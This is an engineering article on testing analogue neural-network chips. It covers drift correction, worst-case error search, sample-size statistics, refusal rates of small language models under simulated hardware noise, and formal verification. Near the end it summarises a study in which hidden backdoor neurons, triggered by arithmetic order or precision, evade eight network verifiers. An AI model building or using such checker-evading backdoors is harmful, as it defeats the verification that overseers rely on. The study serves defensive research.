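| B | 0.05 | 56% | 98% |
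| C | 0.07 | 44% | 78% |

The average is back at 100%, but an image of class C that originally scored 8 for A, 7 for B and 10 for C now scores 9.9, 6.9 and 7.8, so the chip wrongly answers A. An image of class A that originally scored 10, 7 and 8 now scores 12.4, 6.9 and 6.2, so the chip still correctly answers A.

A separate factor for each column would fully correct the drift in this example. But if class C depended on two devices with drift coefficients of 0.05 and 0.09, no single factor for that column could restore both.

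### How failures appear

Differences in drift usually cause accuracy to decline slowly, and the decline may be much larger for some classes than for others. If a classifier has 100 equally common classes and one fails completely, overall accuracy falls by only about one percentage point, so accuracy needs to be checked for each class.

A temperature change can cause a sudden loss, as it did on Xu and colleagues' optical chip when run without temperature control. Such a loss should largely disappear when the chip returns to its original temperature. A loss that remains suggests a broken part, such as a converter. A faulty reference device can be especially harmful because the chip uses it to scale many outputs.

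### A monitoring schedule

Under the drift law, conductance falls by the same proportion each time the age of the weights increases tenfold, which is 11% for a ν of 0.049. Checks should therefore be frequent soon after writing and less frequent later. Renaudineau and colleagues read 3,456 resistive devices at widening intervals, 8, 20 and 90 days after programming. A chip in service also needs regular checks for faults unrelated to drift.

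A car's vision chip might have the following schedule. The intervals and temperature step are illustrative, and a real product would need values based on its own measurements.

| When | Check | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At start-up and after every 5 °C change | Column currents at fixed voltages | Update the scaling factors |
| Every day | A short set of fixed images from every class | Recalibrate if a class falls below its warning limit |
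| 1 hour, 10 hours, 4 days and 6 weeks after writing, then monthly | The full set of fixed images | Recalibrate or rewrite |

If every check uses the same images, a change in the results comes from the chip and not from a new sample. Running each image several times separates lasting changes from read noise. The checks should record scores as well as answers. In the three-class example, C's lead over A shrinks from 2.0 to 0.1 in the first hour, while the answer is still right. The images must also be different from those used for recalibration, since a check on the same images could miss errors on others.

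The chip should go out of service if any of these remains true after one recalibration and a repeat of the check:

- A class is below its minimum accuracy.
- A reference image marked as critical to safety gets a wrong answer.
- The temperature or a correction factor is outside the range covered by earlier tests.

The car would then switch to a digital backup or turn the function off. The chip would need a repair or a rewrite of its weights, then new tests, before it could return to service.

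### Which tests to repeat

After every recalibration, the chip computes a slightly different function from the one that passed the original tests. Skipping recalibration doesn't preserve the tested function, because drift also changes it. Reloading old correction factors doesn't restore it, because the conductances have changed.

If a single scaling factor corrects the drift, engineers can test the chip in advance at several ages and temperatures. An update within the tested range then needs only the fixed reference images. Batch-normalisation recalibration changes two numbers for every column, which gives too many combinations to test beforehand, so it requires a new test of accuracy in each class and of any safety-relevant behaviour.

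After a full rewrite of its weights, a chip should be tested as if it were new, because every device receives a new programming error. If the chip runs a language model, its refusal tests should be repeated even if its average accuracy has not changed. Programming noise can weaken refusals by a different amount at each writing, as it did in simulations by Büchel and colleagues. Simulations of the general design remain useful as long as the chip's measured errors stay within the simulated range.

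This much testing could make it impractical to rewrite the weights often. A network that tolerates drift with simple corrections may be safer than a slightly more accurate one whose weights must be rewritten every week.

### A chip that computes with drift

*A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*, published in July 2026 by a team led by Peking University, describes a chip whose calculation depends on drift. The chip is built for neural dynamical systems, in which a neural network predicts how something changes and a solver follows that change in small steps. Large steps are fast but inaccurate, so a conventional solver tries a step, estimates the error and tries a smaller step if the error is too large. The chip carries out this search through changes in conductance, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Researchers Developed the World’s First Phase-Change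 Memristor-Based Neural Dynamical System Chip*.

*Turning a Flaw into Feature* (Maier, 2026) describes the process. The chip programs a phase-change device to a conductance that represents a possible step size. The conductance then drifts at a rate the team has measured, and the step size changes with it. If the estimated error is still too large, the chip programs the device again and repeats the search. Other phase-change devices hold the network's weights.

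The task was to reconstruct the folded surface of the brain from scans. One iteration took 2.12 milliseconds at an error tolerance of 10⁻⁷. According to Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026), the chip was 3.82 to 36.27 times faster than other specialised chips and used 11.75 to 24.73 times less power. The paper also reports that the chip was 50 to 478 times faster than an Nvidia A100 GPU, but this figure combines hardware measurements with simulations. Maier notes that the gains apply to this calculation, not to neural dynamical systems in general.

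The error check makes drift easier to tolerate here because, if a device drifts to an unsuitable step size, the solver can detect the resulting error and try again, though this takes extra time. But the check only measures error in the solver's steps and does not test whether the network's weights are still correct. If the weights drifted, the chip could precisely solve the wrong equation, so they would still need the same monitoring and correction as on other analogue chips.

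## Testing a trained chip before use

Suppose 1,000 chips receive the same weights. The network classifies 95% of images correctly on 990 of them, but only 45% on the other ten. The average is 94.5%, just half a percentage point below the good chips, yet a car that relied on one of the ten bad chips would be dangerous. Whoever approves the chips has to find out how bad the worst ones are, how common they are and which inputs they get wrong.

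### Searching for the worst errors

Most studies estimate the effect of device errors by Monte Carlo simulation. Software repeatedly draws a random error for every weight, to represent a newly written chip, and measures the network's accuracy. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, instead searched for the combination of errors that lowers accuracy most. They limited each weight's error to 0.03, or about 3%, on the assumption that a write-and-check loop keeps every weight that close to its target.

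The number of right answers changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The team replaced it with a smooth score based on the gap between the output for the right class and the highest other output. Gradient descent then adjusts the errors while the trained weights stay fixed. The objective also includes the size of the largest error. The software varies the balance between the score and this size until it finds the most harmful errors within the limit.

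| Accuracy in % | No errors | Worst of 100,000 random draws | Worst found by the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.1 | 97.3 | 7.4 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.2 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.6 | 66.4 | 0.1 |

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the search took 20 minutes and the random draws took 90 hours.

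The damaged digit classifier also had higher average confidence on the digits it got wrong (0.90) than on those it got right (0.47). A safety system that sends low-confidence answers to a backup would therefore let most of the errors through.

Tighter write limits improve worst-case accuracy, but they make programming very slow. To keep worst-case accuracy within 5% of normal accuracy, the limit had to fall from 0.03 to 0.009 for LeNet, 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.003 for ConvNet. On Tiny ImageNet, worst-case accuracy was below 20% even with a limit of 0.001.

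The team also tried two kinds of training. One adds random errors to the weights, as in hardware-aware training. The other runs the search at every training step and calculates the gradient with the worst errors in place.

| Worst-case accuracy in % | Ordinary training | Random errors | Worst errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 7.4 | 18.6 | 98.3 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
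| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 34.8 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |

Training against the worst errors almost solves the problem for the smallest network but does little for the hardest task. Even the 98.3% is not a guarantee, because a better search might find worse errors, and only a proof could rule them out.

### The odds of a very bad chip

*Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2023) puts the probability of the worst case happening by chance below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and concludes that engineers can ignore it under natural conditions. A rough calculation supports this. If the worst case required just 333 independent errors to have particular signs, its probability would be (½)³³³, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and these networks have far more than 333 weights. The calculation does not cover errors with a common cause, such as heat,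 or an attacker who chooses the errors.

The random draws in the first table are more worrying for a manufacturer. In their worst draws, ConvNet lost 25 percentage points of accuracy and ResNet-18 lost 40 on Tiny ImageNet. If the error model is right, a company that sells 100,000 such chips should expect about one to lose that much accuracy.

The 2023 paper therefore recommends a low percentile as the measure of a realistic worst case. The 1st percentile is the accuracy that 99% of chips exceed. To estimate it, the engineer simulates many chips, sorts their accuracies from lowest to highest and takes the value 1% of the way up the list. With 10,000 simulated chips, Yan and colleagues could estimate it to within 0.9 percentage points. They report that studies usually simulate about 300, which is enough to estimate the average accuracy. But a sample of 300 has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing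 no chip from the worst 1%.

The TRICE training method raises 1st-percentile accuracy by changing the noise used in training. It draws errors from a bell curve but lowers every value above a threshold to that threshold, so the average error is negative. Across the noise levels tested, the gain over ordinary noise training was up to 26% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and up to 12% and 16% on two simulated ferroelectric devices. When the device errors were very small or very large, TRICE did about as well as the other methods.

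The paper's explanation for the gains is less convincing. According to the paper, a network has a better low percentile if the loss has a steep slope at the trained weights, which noise with a non-zero average encourages. The derivation approximates the bell curve's cumulative distribution with a straight line. An exact calculation for one weight, with a curvature of 1 and an error of standard deviation 1, gives the opposite result. In 1% of cases, the loss rises by more than 3.3 with no slope and by more than 5.0 with a slope of 1. TRICE may still work for some other reason, but engineers should test it on their own network.

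Writing weights to the chip more accurately can also improve the worst chips. In *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe SWIM, a method that concentrates the write-and-check effort on the weights whose errors would raise the loss most. They report that choosing the largest weights, or choosing by layer, is unreliable. SWIM stops when the network reaches a target accuracy, so the final test should use data that wasn't used to decide when to stop.

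### Inputs that fail first

Some inputs are much more likely than others to go wrong on analogue hardware. Sharma, Ravikumar and colleagues (2026), in *Input Loss Curvature as a Predictor of Sample Vulnerability to Hardware-Noise*, counted images that a digital network classified correctly and a simulated phase-change chip got wrong. They then compared this failure rate with each image's curvature, defined as

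curv(x) = average over v of |∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)|.

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image x, v is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and h is a small step (0.001). The team averaged over ten patterns. High curvature means a tiny change to the image changes the gradient a lot.

| Failures on the simulated chip, in % | Lowest-curvature tenth of images | Highest-curvature tenth |
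| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 29.7 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 8.5 | 44.4 |

The high-curvature images often showed blurred or partly hidden objects, or unusual viewpoints. A car's camera captures similar images in fog and heavy traffic, so testing its chip only on clear photographs would make the chip look safer than it is. The absolute rates are probably too high for a well-prepared chip, because the simulations used neither hardware-aware training nor drift correction. The ranking is still useful because the engineer can calculate curvature from the digital network before the chip is made, and then include more of the vulnerable images in the test.

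### What to measure

A test report needs at least these figures:

- The mean accuracy over all chips, in total and for each class.
- The accuracy of the worst chip, along with the number of chips tested. The worst of 100 chips will usually be worse than the worst of ten, even if the design is the same.
- A low percentile, such as the 1st or 5th.
- The answer-change rate, which is the probability that two runs of the same input give different answers.

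If a network labels an image "stop" in 97 of 100 runs and "go" in three, 291 of the 4,950 possible pairs of runs disagree, so the image's answer-change rate is 5.9%. The engineer should calculate this rate separately for repeated reads of one chip, new writes to the same chip and different chips.

Two chips can be equally accurate and still give different answers on many inputs. Suppose each misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, and only 40 of those images are the same. Then one chip is right and the other wrong on 120 images, or 12%. A test on the first chip would be a poor guide to how the second classifies any particular image.

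### A test plan

The numbers below suit a vision chip for a car and are only a starting point.

| What to vary | Suggested test | What it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 60, from several production batches | Manufacturing differences |
| Writes | 5 per chip, on 10 of the chips | Programming noise |
| Reads | 20 per input, spread over a day | Read noise |
| Temperature | Lowest, normal and highest permitted | Unequal response to heat |
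| Age | 1 hour, 1 day, 1 month and the longest time between rewrites | Drift |
| Stuck devices | 20 random patterns at each fault rate | Sensitivity to broken devices |

Repeated reads should be spread out over time because much of the read noise changes slowly. In the small crossbar used earlier, the car brakes when output 1 is below −0.18, and the correct output is −0.20. The read-noise formula for phase-change memory gives this output a standard deviation of about 0.025 one second after writing, so over many independent readings the car would fail to brake about one time in five. But 100 readings taken within a millisecond would share most of their noise and might all agree, which would suggest an answer-change rate of zero.

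Testing every combination would take too long. Testing month-old weights means waiting a month after writing them, and rewriting them resets their age, so testing five writes at that age on one chip would take five months. Different chips can cover different ages, but the plan must still include the harshest combinations, such as the oldest weights at the highest temperature, because older weights leave less margin for a change in temperature. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) gives another reason to vary both age and chip. Standard noisy training assumes that the noise level is the same on every device and never changes, so the network may have no protection if the level varies.

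A precise estimate of the 1st percentile needs 10,000 samples, which is too many to collect from physical chips, so it has to come from simulation. Real chips can then be used to check the simulator. If the simulator is right, about 5% of real chips, or three in 60, should fall below its 5th percentile. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so finding that many would suggest that the simulator is too optimistic. Simulation can also be slow. When Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) modelled circuits transistor by transistor, 1,000 draws for one input took almost a day, whereas computing formal bounds took seconds.

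Testing a sample of chips only shows whether the design is sound. Yan and colleagues advise testing the accuracy of each programmed chip as well, since a random sample could miss a disastrously inaccurate one. Testing on 1,000 images measures an accuracy near 95% to within about 1.4 points, which is enough to catch a chip at 45%. If a chip fails and the manufacturer reprograms it until it passes, the last test should use new images, because the chip may have passed the earlier test by luck.

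### How many trials are enough

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a chip completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%. A rate above 1% is therefore unlikely, but the rate may still be above zero. With one failure in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

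The trials must be independent for this to work. Suppose the engineer runs 100 trials on each of three chips and sees no failures. The sample size for estimating the share of defective chips is only three. The upper bound on that share is then 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, so more than half of all chips could be defective.

| To show that fewer than this share of chips are bad | Chips needed, with none bad |
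| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The 60 chips in the test plan can therefore support a limit of 5%, but not one of 1%.

For the failure rate over all chips and inputs, the truth lies between 300 trials and three. If m trials share each chip, a common approximation for the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between trials on the same chip. With n = 300, m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, n_eff is about 28, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 10%. With ρ = 0.5 it is 40%. Three chips without a failure give no information about ρ, so the engineer has to estimate it from other data or test more chips.

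The same reasoning applies to average accuracy. If the standard deviation is 2 points between chips, 1 point between writes and 0.5 points between reads, the variance of the overall mean is

2²/C + 1²/(C·W) + 0.5²/(C·W·R),

where C is the number of chips, W the number of writes per chip and R the number of reads per write. Three chips with ten writes and ten reads each give a standard error of 1.2 points. Thirty chips with five writes and two reads each also take 300 runs, but the standard error is only 0.4 points. Extra reads are cheap, but they are a poor substitute for extra chips.

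### Injecting stuck devices

Some devices will break after the chip leaves the factory. Fault-injection testing imitates these failures, usually in software. PyTorchFI and Ares, two tools that *Unicorn-CIM* (2025) cites, can insert faults into a digital copy of a network. On a real chip, the engineer can set chosen devices to their lowest or highest conductance and leave them out of the correction loop. This imitates stuck devices without damaging the chip.

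The fault rates should cover the range where networks begin to fail. In the simulations by Rasch and colleagues described earlier, this began with as few as 0.02% of devices stuck at the maximum. Each random pattern counts as one trial, so 20 patterns without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 14%. The engineer should also inject faults into the devices whose weights most affect the loss, and simulate the failure of a whole column, because a faulty converter affects many weights at once.

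The test should also record whether the chip's monitoring detects each fault. A fault that triggers a switch to a digital backup is much less dangerous than one that lowers accuracy just as much but passes the start-up check.

### Refusals on noisy hardware

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and analogue hardware disturbs the weights this behaviour depends on. The most direct evidence comes from the refusal tests by Büchel and colleagues described earlier. They used the XSTest benchmark, which also includes harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The table shows the mean and standard deviation over ten draws of the simulated chip noise, along with results for versions retrained to work with 4-bit weights.

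| Refusal rate in % | Phi-3-mini: harmful | Phi-3-mini: harmless | Llama-3.2-1B: harmful | Llama-3.2-1B: harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 82.0 | 18.4 | 77.0 | 8.0 |
| Original, chip noise | 73.3 ± 6.7 | 11.4 ± 4.4 | 79.1 ± 8.7 | 11.4 ± 4.1 |
| 4-bit version | 84.5 | 19.2 | 94.5 | 29.6 |
| 4-bit version, chip noise | 82.0 ± 3.3 | 17.2 ± 1.8 | 92.6 ± 2.1 | 30.7 ± 5.7 |

Noise made the original Phi-3-mini refuse fewer harmful and harmless prompts, and made Llama refuse slightly more of both. The gap between the two refusal rates shrank by less than 2 percentage points in each model. So noise seems to have changed how readily the models refuse more than how well they tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

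On average, Llama refused slightly more harmful prompts with noise than without. But if its scores follow a bell curve, it would refuse fewer than 65% of them on about one chip in 20. For Phi-3-mini, the corresponding figure is 62%. Both are rough estimates, because ten draws are too few to measure the spread precisely. Phi-3-mini's true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 4.6 to 12.3 points.

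Noise also made Phi-3-mini worse at following instructions. The share of prompts in the IFEval benchmark whose instructions it followed completely fell from 51.9% to 44.8%. Operators often state safety rules as instructions, so a model on a noisy chip could break those rules even if its refusal rate had not changed. The version retrained with simulated chip errors scored 48.6% without noise and 49.8% with it, so its loss came mainly from the retraining.

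The 4-bit results can only partly replace tests on analogue hardware. The 4-bit Llama refused 30% of harmless prompts, which shows that compressing a model can greatly change its safety behaviour. But these results can't separate the effect of rounding from that of retraining, which also made Llama more cautious when Büchel and colleagues prepared it for analogue chips. Rounding also gives every digital chip the same weights, so testing a 4-bit model can't measure how much refusal rates vary between analogue chips.

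There is less evidence for larger models. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*, earlier studies of language models on analogue hardware used models of only 1 to 3 billion parameters. Newer work often measures only ability. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* tests several model families on text prediction, reasoning and mathematics, but lists no benchmarks for refusals.

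Noise tolerance may also depend on the type of model. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) reports that, on a hybrid cluster of 16 analogue chips, diffusion language models withstood 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as models that write one token at a time. Diffusion models refine many tokens over several rounds, and the paper attributes their greater tolerance partly to committing to each token later. This could help with refusals, because a conventional model that starts its answer with "Sure" can't revise that word. But the result concerns general noise tolerance, so it doesn't establish that refusals are safer.

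A manufacturer running refusal tests on newly written chips should set a minimum refusal rate for each chip instead of an average for the whole batch. The model should always pick its most probable next token during these tests, so that differences between runs come from the hardware. Graders should count garbled answers separately from refusals, or a badly damaged chip could appear unusually safe. A chip that refuses all of 200 harmful prompts could still answer up to 1.5% of similar ones.

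## Proving limits on what a chip can output

Formal verification aims to prove limits on a chip's output for every case within a defined range, including cases an engineer has not tested. The engineer chooses a set of inputs and a range for every hardware error, then computes a region that contains every output the chip could produce under those conditions. If the region contains no unsafe output, no chip within the chosen ranges can produce one for those inputs. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the chip, so it may not hold for a real chip if the model is inaccurate.

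The exact set of possible outputs is usually too hard to compute, so most methods compute a larger region, called an enclosure, that is certain to contain it. If the enclosure contains no unsafe outputs, the chip is proved safe, but if it does contain some, the chip may still be safe because the enclosure can include outputs the chip never produces. A verification method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true.

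### Two uncertain weights

Output 1 of the small crossbar used earlier is 0.5 × input 1 − 1.0 × input 2, and the car brakes if it is below −0.18. The inputs are 0.2 and 0.3. If each weight may be wrong by up to 4%, the first lies between 0.48 and 0.52 and the second between −1.04 and −0.96. The extreme outputs are:

- lowest: 0.2 × 0.48 − 0.3 × 1.04 = −0.216
- highest: 0.2 × 0.52 − 0.3 × 0.96 = −0.184

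Both are below −0.18, so the car brakes on every chip whose weights are in this range. This short calculation covers infinitely many chips.

With weight errors of up to 6%, the highest output is −0.176 and the proof fails. The danger is real in this case, because a chip with weights of 0.53 and −0.94 would not brake. The proof also fails with weight errors of up to 4% if sensor noise can move each input by 0.01, because the highest output is then −0.169.

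### Why enclosures grow with depth

The calculation above, called interval arithmetic, gets less useful with every layer. The width of a neuron's output interval is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the size of its weight. If the sizes of each neuron's weights add up to 2, the intervals double in width at each layer and are about 1,000 times as wide after ten. Errors in the weights widen them further.

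Some of this growth is an artefact of interval arithmetic. Suppose a signal between 0.9 and 1.1 passes unchanged through two neurons, and the next layer subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

A zonotope avoids this by recording where the uncertainty came from. It represents the signal as 1 + 0.1β, where β can be any number between −1 and 1. Both neurons carry the same β, so the subtraction gives exactly 0.

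Zonotopes can overestimate the range of a product. Suppose a manufacturing error α, between −1 and 1, affects both a signal and the weight that multiplies it, so that each equals 1 + 0.5α. The product is 1 + α + 0.25α², which lies between 0.25 and 2.25. A zonotope can't represent α², so the program replaces it with an unrelated number between 0 and 1, which widens the calculated range to 0 to 2.25. A polynomial zonotope keeps the squared term and therefore the correct range.

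The non-linear function also complicates the proof. If a neuron replaces negative sums with zero, and the computed bounds on its sum allow both positive and negative values, the program can treat the two signs as separate cases. Splitting is exact, but each such neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce over a billion. Faster methods use one slightly larger region that contains both cases.

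### Process variation in a 130-nanometre circuit

In May 2026 Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues used polynomial zonotopes to verify analogue networks under process variation. Their neuron, designed for a 130-nanometre process, adds its input currents on a wire. A current mirror then copies the sum but blocks negative values, and further transistors scale the copy by the weight. Each weight is a 6-bit code in a digital register, so only the arithmetic is analogue.

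More than 50 parameters describe how manufacturing affects the transistors. The team simulated one neuron many times and found that two of them, φ₁ and φ₂, explained most of the variation in its output. Both influence the voltage at which one type of transistor turns on. For each of the 64 weight codes, the team then fitted a cubic formula for the weight the circuit really applies:

w̃ = Σ a_lm φ₁^l φ₂^m + φ₃, with l + m ≤ 3.

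The formula has ten coefficients a_lm. φ₁ and φ₂ are normally 1, and φ₃ is a small term that covers all the other parameters. The simulations for these fits took 12 minutes. The results apply to any network built from the same neuron, although convolutional networks need new coefficients.

The polynomial terms matter because the same φ₁ and φ₂ appear in every layer. In an example from Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, the polynomial zonotope proved the answer correct. A zonotope with only linear terms was so much larger that it crossed the boundary between two classes.

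The team tested four small networks. Two recognise handwritten digits in images of 14 × 14 pixels. One of these is fully connected, with 10 hidden neurons, and the other is convolutional, with a 7 × 7 filter that slides over the image, followed by a layer of 64 neurons. The times below are for one input. The team simulated 1,000 circuits transistor by transistor on a 32-core workstation, but computed the enclosures on a home computer.

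| Network | Simulation | Enclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 1.5 hours | 9.5 seconds |
| Iris | 14 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Digits, fully connected | 8.2 hours | 1.8 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 23.4 hours | 3.4 seconds |

The next table gives the verified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose answers are proven to stay correct under every modelled error. At 2σ, for example, φ₁ and φ₂ may each be up to two standard deviations from normal.

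| Accuracy in % | Nominal | Verified, 1σ | Verified, 2σ | Verified, 3σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 98 | 96 | 95 | 27 |
| Iris | 92 | 88 | 83 | 48 |
| Digits, fully connected | 87 | 78 | 71 | 59 |
| Digits, convolutional | 93 | 81 | 64 | 28 |

The convolutional network's verified accuracy of 64% means that every modelled circuit within 2σ gets the same 64 of the 100 test images right. Each circuit may get many more right, so verified accuracy is a lower limit on the accuracy of the worst circuit. A search for harmful errors, like the one by Yan and colleagues in the previous section, gives an upper limit because it produces an actual bad example.

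### What the proofs cover

Much of the time saved comes from replacing a transistor-level simulation with a ten-term formula, so random draws from that formula would also be fast. The enclosure's advantage over random draws is that it covers every value between them.

The formula doesn't fully describe the circuit. On average, the 3σ enclosures contained between 97.8% and 99.5% of the simulated outputs. If φ₁ and φ₂ are independent, 99.5% of circuits should have both within 3σ. For the fully connected digit network, about 22 outputs in 1,000 fell outside the enclosure, but circuits outside the parameter range would account for only about five. Some circuits inside the range therefore seem to produce outputs that the proof rules out. Such an output can still lead to the right answer, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. A wider range for φ₃ could include these circuits but would lower the verified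 accuracy.

The team also overestimates how many circuits its 2σ results cover. If the two parameters are independent, both are within two standard deviations in only 0.954² = 91% of circuits, and the other 9% have at least one outside that range. The team concludes that about 95% of circuits could go into production and only about 5% may be faulty, but those figures count circuits by a single parameter. Covering 95% of circuits would take a range of about 2.24σ, and verified accuracy falls quickly beyond 2σ.

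A circuit within the range may still work poorly. At 2σ, the breast cancer network loses only three points, but the convolutional network loses 29. The convolutional network's figure is also imprecise, since 64 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 54% to 73%.

In the paper's table, the convolutional network has the lower verified accuracy at 2σ and 3σ, even though the paper describes convolutional networks as more robust to process variation because a filter has far fewer weights than a full matrix. The convolutional network also has an extra layer, so its lower verified accuracy could come from real sensitivity to variation or from a looser enclosure. Searching for a failing circuit on each unverified image would help distinguish these explanations.

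The model omits device mismatch and noise, which the team leaves for future work. It also omits the effects of temperature and ageing on transistors. Weights stored as bits don't drift as conductances do, but a proof for a crossbar, which stores weights as conductances, would also need ranges for programming noise, read noise and drift.

A manufacturer could still use the method by measuring φ₁ and φ₂ on test transistors beside each chip and rejecting any chip whose values fall outside the verified range. If the model covered all of the circuit's possible behaviour, the proof would then apply to every chip sold, rather than to an estimated share of them.

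### Adding device mismatch

An earlier paper on the same circuit, *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations* (2025), models differences between neurons on one chip. It multiplies each neuron's output by 1 + αε in the first layer and by 1 + βε in later ones. Each neuron has its own ε between −1 and 1, and α is larger than β because the first-layer circuit has more transistors. A 75-second simulation of a two-neuron circuit was enough to set α and β.

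The paper compares plain zonotopes with a method that splits every uncertain neuron into two cases. For the digit network, both took less than a second, while the transistor-level simulations took 45 hours. The nominal network classified 87 of the 100 digits correctly, and zonotopes verified 74. On Iris, the nominal network classified 69 of 75 flowers correctly, of which zonotopes verified 59 and splitting verified 63. The paper doesn't state the error range used for these counts. Results also varied by digit, with zonotopes verifying all ten correctly recognised sixes but only two of the six correctly recognised fours.

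With the range set to one standard deviation, which covers 68% of the errors in a single neuron, the enclosures contained 94% of the digit network's simulated outputs. This is partly because independent errors tend to cancel, while a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign. The sum of 100 equal, independent errors is typically 10 times the size of one error, but it can be as large as 100 times. A proof about mismatch can therefore fail on a network that would work on practically every real chip. Process variation shifts all the neurons together, so its worst case is much more likely to occur.

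Requiring an image to pass both papers' tests doesn't guarantee the real circuit's output, because the two kinds of error can add up. In the braking example, the output of −0.20 is 0.02 below the threshold. If process variation can move it by at most 0.015 and mismatch by at most 0.012, each proof succeeds alone. Together the two errors can move it by 0.027, and the car might not brake. A guarantee for the real circuit needs one model that includes both.

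### Worst-case bounds for a crossbar

Proofs about crossbars also have to assume that all the errors push the output in the same direction. *Formal Verification of Error Bounds for Resistive-Switching-based Multilevel Matrix-Vector Multipliers* (Coşkun, Jha and colleagues, 2025) calculates the largest possible error in a column's output for any combination of weights and inputs. In the first test, weights and inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 3, and every conductance and voltage may be wrong by 1%.

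| Inputs per column | Largest correct output | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 1.81 |
| 20 | 180 | 3.62 |
| 40 | 360 | 7.24 |
| 80 | 720 | 14.47 |

The bound is always about 2% of the largest output, because the two 1% errors compound to 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201. In absolute terms, it grows eightfold as the number of inputs rises from 10 to 80, whereas the typical sum of independent errors would grow less than threefold.

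Trying every combination took 29 minutes for 10 inputs and more than a day for 20. The team's faster method, which builds the answer for a long column from the answers for shorter ones, took 1.4 seconds for 20 inputs.

Coşkun and colleagues then applied the method to published measurements of a real array of 32 × 32 devices. The devices varied so much that some had zero conductance at each of the four weight levels. The largest possible error was 96, the whole output range, so the chip could output zero for any input. The team concludes that this technology isn't ready for safety-critical uses that require error bounds.

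The method also identifies the weights and inputs that cause the largest error, so designers can see what to fix. If every conductance stayed within 10% of its nominal value, the bound would fall to 20.3. Perfect conductances would still leave a bound of 11.4, because the design spaces the four levels unevenly. Lowering the top level would reduce this to 4.1.

### Proofs about digital networks can fail too

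Proofs about digital networks are an imperfect standard for judging analogue chips, because most of them describe a network with exact real numbers, while the computer that runs it uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Each sum is rounded, so the order of addition can affect the result. In the usual 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 has too many digits to store and is rounded to 2⁵³. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gives 1. Processors that share a calculation may add the parts in a different order from one run to the next.

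*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows how an attacker can hide a neuron in a digit classifier. The neuron detects the order or precision of the arithmetic and makes the network give wrong answers in settings the attacker chooses. One such network classified 0.11% of digits correctly when a GPU processed images one at a time, and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

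The team planted four of these backdoors and tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations. Every verifier missed at least the same two. One of these, which responds to precision, activated on the machines tested. The other never did, but the team argues that a verifier should still cover every order a machine might use.

An attacker has to build such a network deliberately, and rounding normally has much smaller effects. But even ordinary rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), a function used inside some networks. Its output should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to 15.000003.

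Some tools analyse the program code itself, including its rounding, but they are far less capable than verifiers that assume exact numbers, which can handle networks with more than a million neurons. Manino and colleagues tested eight of the code-analysing tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

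Engineers can close this gap on digital hardware if they control how the program runs. Szász and colleagues explain that some existing methods become sound if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier copies the machine's order, precision and rounding. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, also makes sound proofs possible. On a digital chip with whole-number weights, such as Loihi 2, the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless a sum overflows.

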